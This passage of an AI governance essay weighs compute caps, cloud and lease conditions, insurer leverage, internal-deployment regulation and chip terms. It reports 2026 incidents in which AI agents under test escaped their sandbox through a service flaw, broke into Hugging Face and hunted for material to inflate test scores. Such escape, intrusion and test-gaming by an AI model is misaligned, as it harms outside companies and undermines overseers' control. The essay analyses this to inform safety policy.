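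Restricting compute won't easily slow algorithmic progress either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps would slow it dramatically. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that countries could eventually build their own chip industries, which would end control through the present supply chain.

Efficiency gains affect the leading developers differently from those who follow them. When a more efficient method appears, OpenAI keeps its data centers and uses the savings to train a better model, so it still needs more chips than anyone else can quickly provide. As methods become more efficient, the power to contain a dangerous capability therefore erodes much faster than the power a cloud company or lender might have to set terms for a frontier developer.

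Conditions for those companies could also depend on features of the company, such as its spending, rather than the size of a training run. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers as companies, for example once their yearly spending on AI research passes a threshold. They note that OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in a 2024 California bill. A cloud contract could copy their approach by requiring outside evaluators at any customer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research.

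### How suppliers responded to the incidents of 2026

Whether time is running out matters only if suppliers, lenders or investors would have used it to attach conditions. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *Never resist correction, shutdown* describes how the agents exploited a flaw in an internal service to reach the internet, then looked for material that would help them score higher in the test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which agents escaped tests and attacked other companies. The following months were a good time for suppliers to demand safety measures, if they were ever going to do so.

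News searches covering Microsoft, investors and insurers found no case in which one of them responded to the incidents by making its business with a developer conditional on a safety measure. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the searches did not cover chipmakers, lenders or other cloud companies, and a supplier could have obtained such a condition privately. The incidents also caused no reported damage, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, so a worse accident might provoke a stronger reaction.

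In September Microsoft published a draft code that would require its own models never to resist correction or shutdown. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for independent audits and an "emergency brake", and said that companies deploying AI should not simply rely on the model makers' assurances, as NDTV's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Calls For 'Emergency Brake' On Advanced AI* reports. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and owns a large stake in the company, so it could have asked OpenAI for such an audit itself, but Nadella addressed his advice to the businesses that use these models.

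Shareholders were no more demanding. The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement criticizing the company's risk-taking. The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories. Anthropic still raised over $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI did delay its listing until 2027, citing safety, but that was the company's own decision.

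Insurers came closest to imposing conditions. MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing the wording of their cyber policies, mainly to decide which losses they cover. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* recommends that insurers ask customers who use AI agents whether a named person is accountable for each system and what stops the system from reaching other data. But Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) finds that exclusions for attacks like the one on Hugging Face are still uncommon, and expects brokers and customers to resist them.

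Insurers may also have more to gain than to lose from waiting. Underwriters of AI policies often run simulations to estimate how likely a system is to err, which Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls a de facto audit. Munich Re offers such cover up to $50 million, a thirtieth of Anthropic's settlement with authors. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurers have never had enough cover to sell, so one that could offer even $2 billion would gain leverage they have not had before, because developers want that cover and can't get it elsewhere.

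Microsoft's record with OpenAI suggests that cloud companies' loss of leverage matters less than the argument for hurrying implies. Microsoft had far more power over OpenAI in 2023 than in 2026, but apart from the companies' joint safety board, it used that power mostly for commercial ends. Unused power can still be worth keeping, but advocates of private conditions have at least as much reason to worry about suppliers' motives as about their shrinking opportunities to set conditions.

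The developers have since made a modest condition much easier to obtain. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, report incidents and track its safety practices, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same (WYSO, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). A cloud company could write that promise into its next contract with either developer. A developer that means to keep the promise would give up almost nothing by accepting the clause, so even a supplier with little leverage could get it. If a developer refused, the public would have useful evidence about whether its promise was sincere.

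### What the law can reach directly

Governments can impose duties on a developer directly instead of relying on a supplier to act for them, but they then have to find out what the developer is doing. This is hardest for models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that such models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones, and may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Because customers never see these models, what regulators know about them comes mostly from the company's own reports.

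The table summarizes their comparison of four sets of rules as of January 2026.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What regulators receive | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, once a company puts a system to work for itself | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports are due only when a model goes on the market |
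| California's SB 53 | Yes, if use is "extensive", which the law does not define | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | No register of developers and no independent verification |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Registers developers but not their internal systems; no independent verification |
| Proposed federal AI risk evaluation act | Partly | Code, data and model weights on request | The ban on noncompliant systems applies only to outside release |

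These rules would not necessarily have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack in advance. OpenAI was testing an internal research model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and companies file incident reports only after something has gone wrong. Quarterly summaries are also slow for systems that change daily. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January, then keeps training and connecting to new tools through February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company need not report again before the next summary if it considers each change minor.

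A state law requiring outside audits could address the lack of verification, because an auditor could read the test results behind a summary. It would work for Google and xAI as well as for developers that rent their compute. But the auditor would need frequent access and would still depend on the company to reveal which systems exist. A cloud company's billing records can reveal computing the customer has not mentioned, but no outside company keeps such records when the developer owns the data center. In that case, a government would probably have to send its own inspectors.

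Officials have also begun to apply pressure without new laws. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 51 members of Congress signed letters demanding an explanation of the incidents and calling for hearings. In October the Trump administration's new AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and fix the harm, or face unspecified consequences.

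### When the state wants something else

The US government's actions against Anthropic in 2026 show how much the government can do without a cloud company's help. Even with many suppliers, a developer with its staff and main business in the United States could hardly ignore that summer's order to block foreign nationals from its top models. But the order concerned who could use the models, so a safety test would not have satisfied it.

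The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Many safety advocates would oppose the aim of that designation. Anthropic evidently preferred losing federal business to giving in, but a threat to its compute would have been much harder to resist. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the government, which could push them to put pressure on Anthropic.

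Having many suppliers makes it easier for a developer to refuse a good safety condition, but also to refuse an order to remove its own safeguards. The second effect is a reason not to try to preserve every supplier's leverage. Protections such as named tests and an independent judge, which were missing from the right Musk claimed over Colossus, would also make it harder for a government to misuse a condition.

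### Terms in chip sales, leases and permits

Several proposals would attach such terms to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a Secure Chips Agreement between states, modeled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, thinks allocations of hundreds of thousands of frontier chips should resemble nuclear cooperation agreements or rights to military bases (CEPA). Barnett wants new chips to work only if they can prove their location, and wants small buyers to rent chips from cloud providers instead of owning them.

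Such terms can bind a buyer between orders only if the chips contain a control that keeps working. Barnett says the technology for monitoring chips must move beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states. A location check also wouldn't show whether a developer had tested its model. Chip terms therefore look more useful for stopping smuggling and enabling later inspections than for enforcing a particular safety practice.

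A lease keeps the landlord in contact with the developer, but eviction is too drastic to be a credible penalty for a missed safety test. A landlord could instead add a surcharge to the rent until an evaluator certified the developer's testing. SB Energy's contracts in Ohio are worth more than $400 billion over 20 years, or about $20 billion a year, so a 5% surcharge would cost OpenAI about $1 billion a year. The money should go to someone other than the landlord, who would otherwise profit from a failed test. OpenAI and Nvidia would both have to agree to add a surcharge to the existing leases, so it is more realistic for a new lease.

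Local governments have their greatest leverage before construction, and developers have already made them promises about water, electricity and noise. A planning board lacks the expertise to judge a model and, in most cases, clear legal authority to try. A federal agency that provides land or money would be better placed. Lee proposes that public funding for AI infrastructure depend on an independent assessment of demand, much as federal projects already require an environmental assessment. An agency could require independent safety evaluators in the same way. The Department of Energy could try this in Pike County, where it controls part of the land, although OpenAI might move its most sensitive training to another site in response.
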